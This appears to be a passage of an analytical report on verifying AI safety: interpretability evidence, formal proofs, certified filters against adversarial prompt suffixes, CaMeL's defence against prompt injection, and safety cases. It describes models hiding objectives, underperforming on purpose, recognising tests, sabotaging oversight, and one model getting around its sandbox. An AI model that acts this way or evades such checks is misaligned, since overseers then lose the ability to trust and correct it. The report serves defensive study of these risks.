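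Amodei argues that developers should be very hesitant to train a model on what interpretability tools reveal. They should keep interpretability separate from training, like a hidden test set, so that it can serve as an independent check. By this standard, a developer who uses an internal direction to remove an unwanted trait, as Bhalla and colleagues did in some of their experiments, should not rely on the same direction to show that the trait is gone.

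Amodei also warns against consulting the tools too often during a single project. Suppose a developer's training always produces a certain fault, and the developer retrains until a version passes an audit that catches the fault 75 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of ten faulty versions will pass. Someone who sees only the audit that was passed will greatly overestimate its value, so the developer needs to report the failed audits too.

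### Whether regulators should ask for internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly presume safety properties that behavioural tests can't verify. They reviewed 21 instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability or put bounds on its bias, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. They conclude that regulators also need evidence from inside the model, though they accept that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to verify what behavioural tests can't.

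Tests can't distinguish a model that hides its objective perfectly from a harmless one, because both produce the same record. But if the tests would expose some models with hidden objectives, passing them is still some evidence of safety, though weak. Interpretability has the same limit, since a model whose objective the tools can't read leaves the same internal record as a harmless one. Like testing, interpretability can therefore strengthen the claim that a model has no hidden objective but can't verify it.

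Their account of what governments demand also depends heavily on interpretation. As they describe it, SB-53 requires developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days. They add the demand to show that a model has no hidden objectives, based on their view of what would make such a report meaningful. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and acknowledge that reviewers may disagree about borderline cases.

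Some of the evidence cited for interpretability is weaker than suggested. For example, in the audit by Marks and colleagues, the successful teams had the training data as well as interpretability tools.

They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts whether a prompt will bring out the claimed behaviour
- activation patching, which replaces activations in one part of the model with those from another input to find out which parts produce the behaviour
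- a comparison showing that the relevant internal structure emerged during safety training

An independent verifier would reproduce the results in a secure computing environment and publish a report whether or not the attempt succeeded. The probe would have to score at least 0.95, meaning that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95 per cent of the time.

The pilot is a sensible way to learn whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it wouldn't test the claims that motivate the paper. It accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a held-out set, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with bioweapons. Behavioural tests can already measure refusals, but nobody has a held-out set of natural hidden objectives. The verifier would also run the developer's own code, so a mistaken interpretation could pass just because it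 was repeatable. Seth and Sankarapu ask for three kinds of evidence because they recognise this danger. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend validating internal indicators before treating them as safety metrics.

Model size is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching on models with more than 405 billion is not yet feasible in secure environments.

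They say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. They also want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims if outsiders can't reproduce internal evidence to the required standard. Regulators could do this now by asking which planted faults a developer's audit can find, how often it finds them, and how often it wrongly flags a harmless model, instead of asking the developer to show that a model has no hidden objectives.

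## Proofs and restrictions built into the system

An audit that finds 90 per cent of faults still misses one in ten. A proof can do better within its scope. If someone proves that a system never takes a certain action on any input of a stated kind, nobody has to search those inputs for one that triggers the action.

Some proofs like this are easy. Suppose an agent can spend money only through a payment program that rejects any transfer above £50. Anyone who reads the program can see that no prompt will get a £60 transfer through, however badly the model behaves. But the agent could still make a hundred transfers of £50, and the proof would remain correct because it covers only the size of each transfer.

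### Proofs about effects on the world

The most ambitious proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group of 17, which includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wants developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to supply a quantitative safety guarantee with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
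- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification, if the world model is right

For an AI that doses chlorine at a water plant, the world model might be a set of equations linking the dose to the concentration in the pipes, with ranges for anything uncertain, such as water flow. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of exceeding a safe concentration. The verifier would have to show that the AI's choices meet this requirement for every combination of values in those ranges.

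Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An attacker could also plant a fault that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's software wouldn't make it fail on the way down to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

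Living things are much harder to model than landers. Dickson argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects over years on a body of about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a valid proof would apply only to the machine it describes, and a customer can't easily check that the machine on the bench, or the chatbot they reach over the internet, matches that description.

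Defenders of the programme reply that Dickson overstates its aims. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can itself contain probabilities, so the programme doesn't depend on proving a failure rate of zero. A reader's comment on Dickson's essay adds that nobody has to simulate a human body to prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens. That is true, but the proof is feasible because it covers only a list of known pathogens, so a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would still get through.

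A guarantee also inherits any doubt about the world model. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the world model is right, and δ the chance that it is wrong. Then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If δ is 1 per cent, a proof that puts ε at one in a billion supports a limit of only about 1 per cent. Better evidence for the world model can lower this limit, but extra work on the proof can't. Monitoring is still useful alongside a proof because it can reveal that the world model is wrong. A sceptical commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the programme, overlooks this in claiming that monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. Another reader of the post asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because most of their effects depend on what a person does after reading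 the answer.

The programme's main public funder has moved towards problems that are easier to specify. ARIA, a British government research agency, originally set out to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, AI then progressed faster than expected, and the agency reallocated £18 million earmarked for fine-tuning models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the programme, considers its biological proposals wildly beyond current science. But in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

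### Certificates for filters

A much narrower guarantee is already possible for the filters that screen prompts. Attackers sometimes add a string of odd tokens to a harmful request so that a filter no longer recognises it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, prove that their method defeats every such addition up to a chosen length, d. For additions at the end of a prompt, it works like this:

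1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again.
3. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any version of it.

Suppose the filter would flag a certain request, and an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end. If d is 20, the fifteenth deletion restores the original request and the filter flags it. It doesn't matter which tokens the attacker chose or how. 21 runs of the filter cover all 10^100 possible endings of 20 tokens.

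The method is therefore at least as accurate on altered requests as the filter is on the originals. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on requests from AdvBench. Llama 2, a general language model, flagged 92 per cent of them, and DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose, flagged all 120 in its test set. With up to 20 deletions from the end, both filters still let through at least 97 per cent of harmless prompts.

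But the proof only shows that the filter's accuracy on one set of prompts carries over to another, and that accuracy is measured with an ordinary test. By the rule of three, a filter that catches 120 requests out of 120 could still miss 2.5 per cent of similar ones. An attacker doesn't need to add any tokens to the requests that the filter already misses. The guarantee also doesn't cover reworded requests, because deleting tokens from the new version won't restore the old one. It would therefore not cover the attacks that Kramár and colleagues disguised as stories.

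Covering more kinds of addition requires many more runs of the filter. For a 70-token prompt, allowing for a block of up to 20 extra tokens anywhere in the text takes about 1,200 runs. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens, it takes more than 10^17. In the experiments, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small classifier. Each extra run also increases the chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake.

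Other certificates cover attackers who replace tokens. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs the filter on each and averages the verdicts. In one version, it hides each token with probability q. If an attacker has replaced d tokens, the system hides all of them in a given copy with probability q^d, and that copy is then the same as if the prompt had not been changed. The replacements can therefore lower the share of flagged copies by at most 1 − q^d.

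Suppose q is 0.9, so each copy is missing about nine-tenths of its text. Suppose also that the filter flags 99 per cent of the copies of a harmful prompt, and that the system blocks any prompt with more than half of its copies flagged. Replacing six tokens can't bring the flagged share below 52 per cent, so the system still blocks the prompt. With seven replacements, the lower bound falls to 47 per cent, and blocking is no longer guaranteed. A higher q would cover more replacements, but the filter would have to recognise harmful requests from even less than the tenth of the text it already has to work with.

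The best results still cover fewer token changes than an attacker would usually make by rewriting one sentence. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, and certified a safety filter based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. For a filter based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region set aside for added text.

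Newer methods extend the certificates, but the overall situation is much the same. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report stronger guarantees with less computation against small changes that preserve meaning, such as synonyms. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) corrects a systematic shift in a model's outputs caused by random, harmless changes to a prompt, which lets the researchers certify more examples. That could help ordinary users who word the same request differently, but an attacker doesn't choose words at random. The researchers also leave long answers for future work.

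### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

These certificates treat the filter as a black box. Researchers who know how a model works inside may be able to prove something about the model itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using tiny models that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These models have only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could check every one and compare the accuracy guaranteed by shorter proofs with the true accuracy.

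The researchers examined the weights and found that the model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They also proved that, for this architecture, a model that is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers must be right on the more varied sequences made from them. This cuts the number of cases to check from roughly the fourth power of the vocabulary size to roughly the cube.

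To shorten the proof further, they approximated parts of the model and assumed the worst about whatever the approximations left out. The table gives averages over 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use approximations as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
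| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the model reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, while loosening the bound by less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs gave much looser bounds. At a given length, proofs gave tighter bounds when the researchers' simplified account was closer to what the model really did. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method mainly as a way to judge explanations of a model's behaviour.

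The method is far from certifying a commercial model. The 95.3 per cent bound leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, although it fails on only about 13,000. To support a harm rate of one in ten million, a proof would need a bound of 99.99999 per cent and formal definitions of a harmful answer and of the inputs the model will receive.

Larger models also have more parts that nobody understands. If each of 100 parts adds an unexplained error of up to 1 per cent, a proof must allow for a total error of 100 per cent. If the errors were random, they would mostly cancel and come to about 10 per cent. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their tiny models, where the worst-case error was sometimes orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suggest using typical errors instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

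### A limit on what training can guarantee

There may also be nothing reassuring to prove about the model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

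P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model receives a prompt. The prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If each sentence of some prompt multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e^β on average, then a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, with ε as the remaining margin.

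This result is worrying because the logarithm makes the number of sentences grow slowly as the bad component gets rarer. With α at one in a billion, β at 10 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Training that made the bad component another million times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add another 0.7.

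The theorem's assumptions are stronger than the phrase "non-zero probability" suggests. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that the difference may fade slowly. A model that behaves badly at random once in a billion answers needn't contain such a component, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

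Nobody knows how to extract these components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of a Llama 2 chat model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The original model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. But the experiments tested traits such as disagreeableness, and the theory scores one sentence at a time, so the results are weak evidence about whether a prompt could get a model to write a long, accurate weapons recipe.

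The theorem gives a reason not to treat a very low harm rate as protection against a determined attacker, though it doesn't prove that every model is breakable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses a different question. It works out how much a model's score on human preferences can improve for a given amount of change from the original model, which doesn't establish what a prompt can make the model produce.

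### Restricting what an agent can do

Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about what a model writes. A developer can accept that the model may write anything and use ordinary software to restrict what happens next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this approach to defend against prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Anna's address in some meeting notes and email her a report. Someone has added a line to the notes telling the agent to send the report to a different address. An ordinary agent reads the notes and decides what to do next in the same process, so the added line can change its plan. With CaMeL, one model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before either model reads the notes. A second model extracts the address but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program labels the address as coming from the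 notes and checks the label against a policy before sending the email.

The added line can't introduce a new step, such as deleting files, because the program is already fixed. It might still make the second model return the wrong address, so the policy has to stop the email, for example by asking the user to confirm any address that came from a document. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox. If the sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can make the model inside it send confidential data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the data in each message came from.

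The protection depends on the policy and on the software that enforces it. The programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some of the language's features make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. It proposes a simpler language designed for security. The design also makes some requests awkward, such as "do whatever Anna's email asks", because nobody can write the full program before reading the email.

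CaMeL does not prevent several other harms. False statements in the notes can still end up in a summary. A malicious user can ask for harm directly, because the design treats the user's request as trusted. The model that writes the program could also be misaligned, and then only the policy would limit what it could do.

Restrictions of this kind also need to work as written. When OpenAI's long-running model got around its sandbox to post on GitHub, the company had a rule that covered the action but no proof that the sandbox enforced it. A small program that checks every outgoing request is a much better candidate for proof than a language model, because engineers can specify exactly what it must do.

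### Deployments that can use guarantees now

A developer can use such guarantees today when the harm is an action that must pass through a small piece of ordinary software. A bank could let an agent read customers' emails and prepare payments, while verified code limits the payees and the daily total. A company could let an agent search a database through a connection that can't change any records. In both cases the guarantee would still hold if the model were jailbroken or updated. It would fail if the agent had another route to the same action, such as a password left in a file it can read.

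Developers can also verify a model's output instead of its behaviour. If a model writes a program and a formal proof that the program meets a specification, a small proof checker can accept or reject the proof. The user then needs to trust the specification and the checker, but not the model. This suits software and chip design, where engineers already write precise specifications, but is of little use for an essay or a diagnosis.

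The certificates for filters are worth having where added text is a common form of attack and the extra computation is acceptable. They can't support the claim that a public chatbot will almost never explain how to make a nerve agent, because an attacker can phrase the request in countless ways and nobody has a formal definition that separates the dangerous answers from the rest of chemistry. Similarly, a hospital can guarantee that its assistant never changes a prescription, but not that the assistant gives patients sound advice.

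## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A hospital that knows its AI assistant can't change a prescription still has to decide whether the assistant may write to patients. It has to weigh that guarantee together with test results, monitoring and staff checks. Engineers in other industries set out this reasoning in a structured argument called a safety case, and Clymer and colleagues drew one up for AI misuse.

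*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also write them for aircraft, railways, cars and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers of the most capable AI models could use them too, to regulate themselves or to satisfy a government.

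### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this chatbot almost never explains how to make a poison". Evidence establishes a fact, such as 520 refusals in a row. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the developer would have to argue that the 520 requests resemble the ones real users will send, and that an upper bound of 0.57 per cent on the failure rate is low enough.

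Developers can easily leave the argument out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which no reasoning connects the evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A careful developer states each argument and records the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call defeaters, then either answers them or admits that it can't.

Safety cases for older technology could start from a complete design. Engineers built an aircraft to a precise specification, listed the ways it could fail and showed how the design dealt with each one. The case then needed little revision until the design changed. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and that further training or new tools can change the risks. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when that firm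 updates it. A safety case for an AI product therefore has to specify the version it covers and the changes that would make the case out of date.

### An example for one hospital

Suppose the hospital wants its assistant to draft letters that tell patients how to take their medicines at home. The hospital's main claim is that over the next six months, with the current version of the model, fewer than one letter in 500,000 will reach a patient with a dangerously wrong dose in it. The table sets out the argument, with invented figures.

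| Step | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't send letters or change prescriptions | Proof about the software that controls its permissions | It may have another route, such as a password in a file |
| At most one draft in 1,000 has a dangerous dose | 3,000 replayed cases with no dangerous dose | Old cases don't include new drugs |
| A dose-checking program catches 98 per cent of dangerous drafts | Test with planted errors | Real errors may differ from planted ones |
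| A pharmacist catches 95 per cent of the rest | Test of pharmacists on the same planted errors | Pharmacists may miss the same errors as the program |
| Conditions stay the same for six months | Monitoring, and a contract that fixes the model version | Monitoring may reveal a change too late |

If every step holds, the rate of dangerous letters is 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20, or one in a million, which is half the limit.

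The pharmacist's check is the weakest step. Pharmacists caught 95 per cent of all the planted errors, but the argument depends on the share they catch of the errors the program missed. The program might compare numbers and overlook a dose written out in words, and a pharmacist might overlook it too, especially if the program has already passed the letter. If pharmacists caught none of the errors the program missed, one letter in 50,000 would be dangerous, ten times the limit.

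To stay within the limit, the pharmacists must catch at least 90 per cent of the errors the program misses. The hospital could show this at 95 per cent confidence if they caught 29 such errors in a row. The program misses only one planted error in 50, so the hospital would have to plant about 1,450 to get 29 misses. Without writing out the argument, staff might have trusted the 95 per cent figure they already had and never run this test.

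### Ways to argue that a model is safe

The hospital relies mainly on safeguards, but developers can argue for safety in other ways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the main types of argument. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

In 2024 Anthropic said inability was probably the cleanest safety argument for the models of the time. If a model can't plan an attack on a power grid, it doesn't matter whether it would try or whether someone jailbreaks it. But the developer has to show that the tests measured the model's full ability. Anthropic's suggestions include reading transcripts of the failures, training the model on the test, and comparing models of different sizes. If a larger model suddenly does worse than a smaller one, it may be underperforming on purpose.

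An argument from safeguards is that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model from causing harm even if it tried. Researchers call this a control argument when the concern is misalignment.

An argument from trust needs a reason to expect good behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) finds that reason in how the model learns. In debate, two copies of a model argue about an answer and a person judges between them, in the hope that honest arguments win. The developer would have to defend four claims:

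- training has come close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither copy could do better by changing its strategy
- in that state, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases
- further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε
- a system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome

The fourth claim limits where a developer could use the argument. The argument might suit a research assistant whose mistakes other people can correct, but not a model that could give someone a nerve agent through a single mistake. It also assumes that the human judges usually reward correct answers, which gets harder as the questions become more difficult.

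### How rising capability weakens the argument from inability

A developer can no longer argue from inability once its model is capable enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well.

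In August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and in September it announced that Astra had reached it. The company's safety case for cyberattacks must therefore rely on safeguards or on trust, and the company needs that case while the model is still in training rather than just before release.

The designation applies only to cybersecurity, so a developer might still argue that the same model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. The best evidence for such a claim is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed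 the core steps, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

This is weak evidence of inability, even for those models. Only nine people completed the core steps, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could use the trial to argue that mid-2025 models didn't transform what beginners could do in a laboratory, but not that they gave no help.

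The result is even weaker evidence about a model like Astra, released more than a year later. If a trial shows that a model helps novices, later models will probably help them too, but a developer can't assume that a finding of no effect will hold for the next model. A new trial may take longer than the gap between releases.

### When safeguards fail together

Developers who can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause harm often point to several layers of safeguards. But the layers may share a weakness, as the program and the pharmacist might in the hospital example. A single cause could then defeat several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

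Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss one harmful request in a million. Now suppose one harmful request in 1,000 uses a cipher that none of the three can decode. Each safeguard might still miss only one in 100 overall, but about one in 1,000 gets past them all. A developer who multiplied the three rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 1,000.

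Let p be the share of harmful requests that each safeguard misses, and β the share of those misses that come from the common cause. With k safeguards, the chance that all of them miss is approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]^k

In the example, p is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The table shows how much difference β makes when each safeguard misses one request in 100.

| Share of misses from the common cause (β) | Requests that get past three safeguards | Requests that get past six safeguards |
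|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a small common cause of failure makes extra safeguards nearly worthless. With β at 10 per cent, doubling the number of safeguards barely reduces the risk, whereas training a single safeguard to decode the cipher removes nearly all of the risk that remains.

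Testing each safeguard separately won't reveal the problem. In a test of 500 harmful requests, each safeguard would miss about five. There is a 61 per cent chance that no request would get past all three, and the developer might then multiply the three miss rates and report a risk of one in a million. But by the rule of three, the 500 requests support an upper limit of only about one in 167 on the combined system's miss rate.

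In the Hugging Face incident, neither the filters nor the monitors were running, so the sandbox had to contain the models on its own. A safety case that counted the company's filters, monitors and sandboxes as three layers of protection would have been wrong about that evaluation.

Developers can also plan for a safeguard to fail. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can halt research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room becomes unavailable, it denies all requests for model output. A fault in the system then interrupts research instead of leaving models running with no means of stopping them. Even when Control Room is working, a model can produce output for up to 35 seconds after someone decides to stop it, so the system can't prevent harm that takes only a few seconds.

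### A model that recognises tests

Evaluation awareness could distort several sources of evidence at once. A misaligned model that recognised a red-team exercise, a replay of old conversations and an internal audit as tests could behave well in all three, so their results may not be separate evidence of safety.

Suppose a safety case uses three test methods, each of which catches 90 per cent of unsafe models and never raises a false alarm. If the methods fail independently, one unsafe model in 1,000 passes all three, so a clean set of results multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1,000. If 5 per cent of unsafe models recognise all three methods and hide their faults, the factor falls to about 20. Adding more methods that the same 5 per cent can evade would not raise it above 20.

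A single fault in a model could also affect safeguards after release. Anthropic describes a model that undermines oversight when a developer uses it to grade tests or monitor other models. If the model covered by a safety case also grades its own tests, the same fault could corrupt both its behaviour and the record of that behaviour. In one of its hypothetical safety cases, Anthropic therefore has a weaker model interpret the stronger model's internal features, after checking that the weaker model has shown no sign of being able to sabotage the work.

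The same hypothetical developer also tries to change whether the model believes it is being tested. The developer tells the model either that it is in a test or that it is talking to a real person with nobody watching, then strengthens an internal direction associated with treating statements as true so that the model accepts the statement. If the model behaves no worse when it believes nobody is watching, it probably isn't behaving well because it recognizes the test. This conclusion holds only if the intervention really changed the belief, which was also hard to confirm in Anthropic's suppression experiments.

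Some safeguards, such as a payment limit, work whether or not the model believes it is in a test. This makes them especially useful alongside behavioural evidence, even though they cover fewer harms.

### The case for many partly independent checks

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Samuel Bowman argues that, for early systems about as capable as human experts, developers can manage without definitive proof of safety if they use enough different checks. These checks, which he calls bumpers, include internal audits, red-teaming and monitoring after release.

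The developer audits the model at several points in training. If an audit reveals misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to a version from before the problem arose, changes the training and tries again. Bowman expects this to produce a passing model within a few attempts, and expects that model to very probably be aligned.

He thinks that no single check is reliable enough, but that half a dozen good ones should together catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in the systems he has in mind. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or in the internal features researchers can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities for harm from many artificial ones.

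The plan depends on how different the checks are. Suppose each check catches 75 per cent of faulty models, and a developer produces ten faulty versions in a row. The table shows the chance that at least one version passes every check.

| Checks | Chance that a faulty version passes |
|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 48% |
| Six independent checks | 0.2% |
| Six checks with a weakness that lets 5 per cent of faulty versions past them all | 40% |

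Bowman acknowledges that repeated retraining can select for models that evade the checks, much as Amodei warned about audits. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three of the checks, a handful of attempts could let a dangerous model through.

He supports the plan by observing that, as of 2025, researchers had seen essentially no natural misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This is some evidence that early faults were easy to detect, but researchers couldn't have seen faults that no method could detect. A test that could catch a fault is also useful only if someone has written it, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

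To look for common causes of failure, Bowman recommends that a red team with full knowledge of the checks train a misaligned model to get past all of them. If the red team succeeds, the developer learns which weaknesses the checks share. If it fails, he regards the result as only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many more ways than any team can try.

Bowman's plan is a sensible way to find and correct faults with existing methods. It is less useful in a safety case because, as Bowman accepts, it largely does without principled arguments that could justify high confidence. He also expects its main assumptions to start failing once models reason much better than people.

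### How developers use safety cases

In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical model that may be able to cause a catastrophe and may also be able to sabotage the tests meant to detect that ability. Anthropic calls them sketches because a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

In the sketch based on interpretability, the developer looks for internal features associated with deception and harmful plans, then monitors them during deployment. The session ends if a high-concern feature becomes active, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. To check the method, the developer applies it to three models with planted faults, without using any knowledge of how they were made.

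Three successes wouldn't be much support for a general claim, and the same is true of the three successful teams in Marks and colleagues' audit. Anthropic says that none of its sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage, and presents them mainly as a way to identify what researchers still need to learn.

By September 2026, OpenAI had proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

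The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, under which developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often a model recognises tests, and set a rate that would block further progress. This addresses the most worrying common cause, but models often recognise a test without mentioning it, so a limit based on their remarks could miss most of the problem.

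The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public deployment, so a safety case that followed them couldn't serve as evidence about a hospital's patient letters. The hospital could use some of the records behind the case, such as records of which behaviours the training rewarded, if OpenAI shared them.

Raj reports that researchers at OpenAI must now link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. The rule at least ensures that somebody has approved the case before the work begins, but how much protection it gives depends on how good the case is and whether reviewers ever reject one.

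OpenAI added in November that a model needs one safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before public release. The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A weakness in the evidence for alignment is therefore more serious at public release than during sandboxed research.

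Reviews at each stage also help the company avoid treating an early approval as permanent. Outside assessors will examine some of the evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors' work complements its safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the September guidelines would be enough but thinks that fully implementing them would be a huge improvement.

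### Whether safety cases come too late

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Many of the cases proposed for AI instead justify releasing a model that has already been trained.

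Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety cases with those in aviation. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A developer that trains a model and then reports finding no serious problem has left out most of what a traditional safety case would contain. Advocates justify AI safety cases by pointing to the success of safety cases in other fields, but Feakins and colleagues think this justification fails if AI developers don't adopt the methods that produced that success.

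The comparison with aviation is partly unfair. Aircraft designers can predict how a change to a wing will affect its strength, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, so they have to rely more on testing the finished model.

But Feakins and colleagues are right that some evidence can come only from earlier stages. For example, a developer may want to argue that an internal detector is reliable because nobody trained the model to evade it. The developer has to prevent such training from the start, since it can't undo a mistake when it writes the safety case. Similarly, a developer that doesn't want to teach a model certain facts about weapons has to decide this before or during training.

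They also object to making a separate case for each stage, such as initial training, because a choice that looks harmless in one case may weaken an argument in another. For instance, if a developer made a model's reasoning harder to read to improve performance, any later argument that relied on monitoring that reasoning would be weaker. OpenAI's guidelines for training could have this problem unless its later reviews re-examine the same claims and evidence.

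### The risk of arguing for a fixed conclusion

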